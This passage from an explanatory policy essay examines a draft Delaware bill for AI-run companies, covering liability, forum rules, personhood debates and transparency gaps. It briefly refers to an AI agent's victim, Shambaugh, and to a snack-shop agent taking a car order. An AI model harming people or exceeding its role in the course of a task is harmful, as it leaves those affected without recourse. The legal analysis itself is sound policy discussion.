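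The plan would have done little for Shambaugh. A victim of an AIC could find its owner's name in a public filing and serve a lawsuit on its registered agent, a human-staffed office in Delaware. But registration would be voluntary, and an operator who wanted to stay anonymous would not register. Individuals could not apply directly, because applicants must be companies or other entities. Applicants must also pay a fee and prove that they have enough capital, which a hobbyist is unlikely to do just to fix bugs in free software.

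Customers might find an AIC harder to deal with than Claudius. The bill treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's public filings, including its statement of purpose. A customer who ordered a car from a snack shop's AI agent could lose because of a document she had never read, though her claim would have been weak anyway. More worryingly, applicants must agree that the Court of Chancery, which normally hears corporate disputes, is the only forum for disputes over their AICs' transactions. Few people with a claim as small as Moffatt's would sue there.

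Rajagopalan, in the paper excerpted by Marginal Revolution, considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient, and thinks the real problem is enforcement. Gervais and Nay (2026) partly agree in *The Phantom Agent*. They propose that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. They argue that this attribution can serve the practical purposes of personhood without giving AI systems legal status. Nay's Delaware plan is compatible with this because the legal person is the company, but it also shields the owner from liability, which attribution does not require.

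According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), the bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the state legislature. Under the bill, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies submit to regulators. The committee running the programme would have to publish a final report, but outsiders could have trouble checking it against what the AI agents had done.
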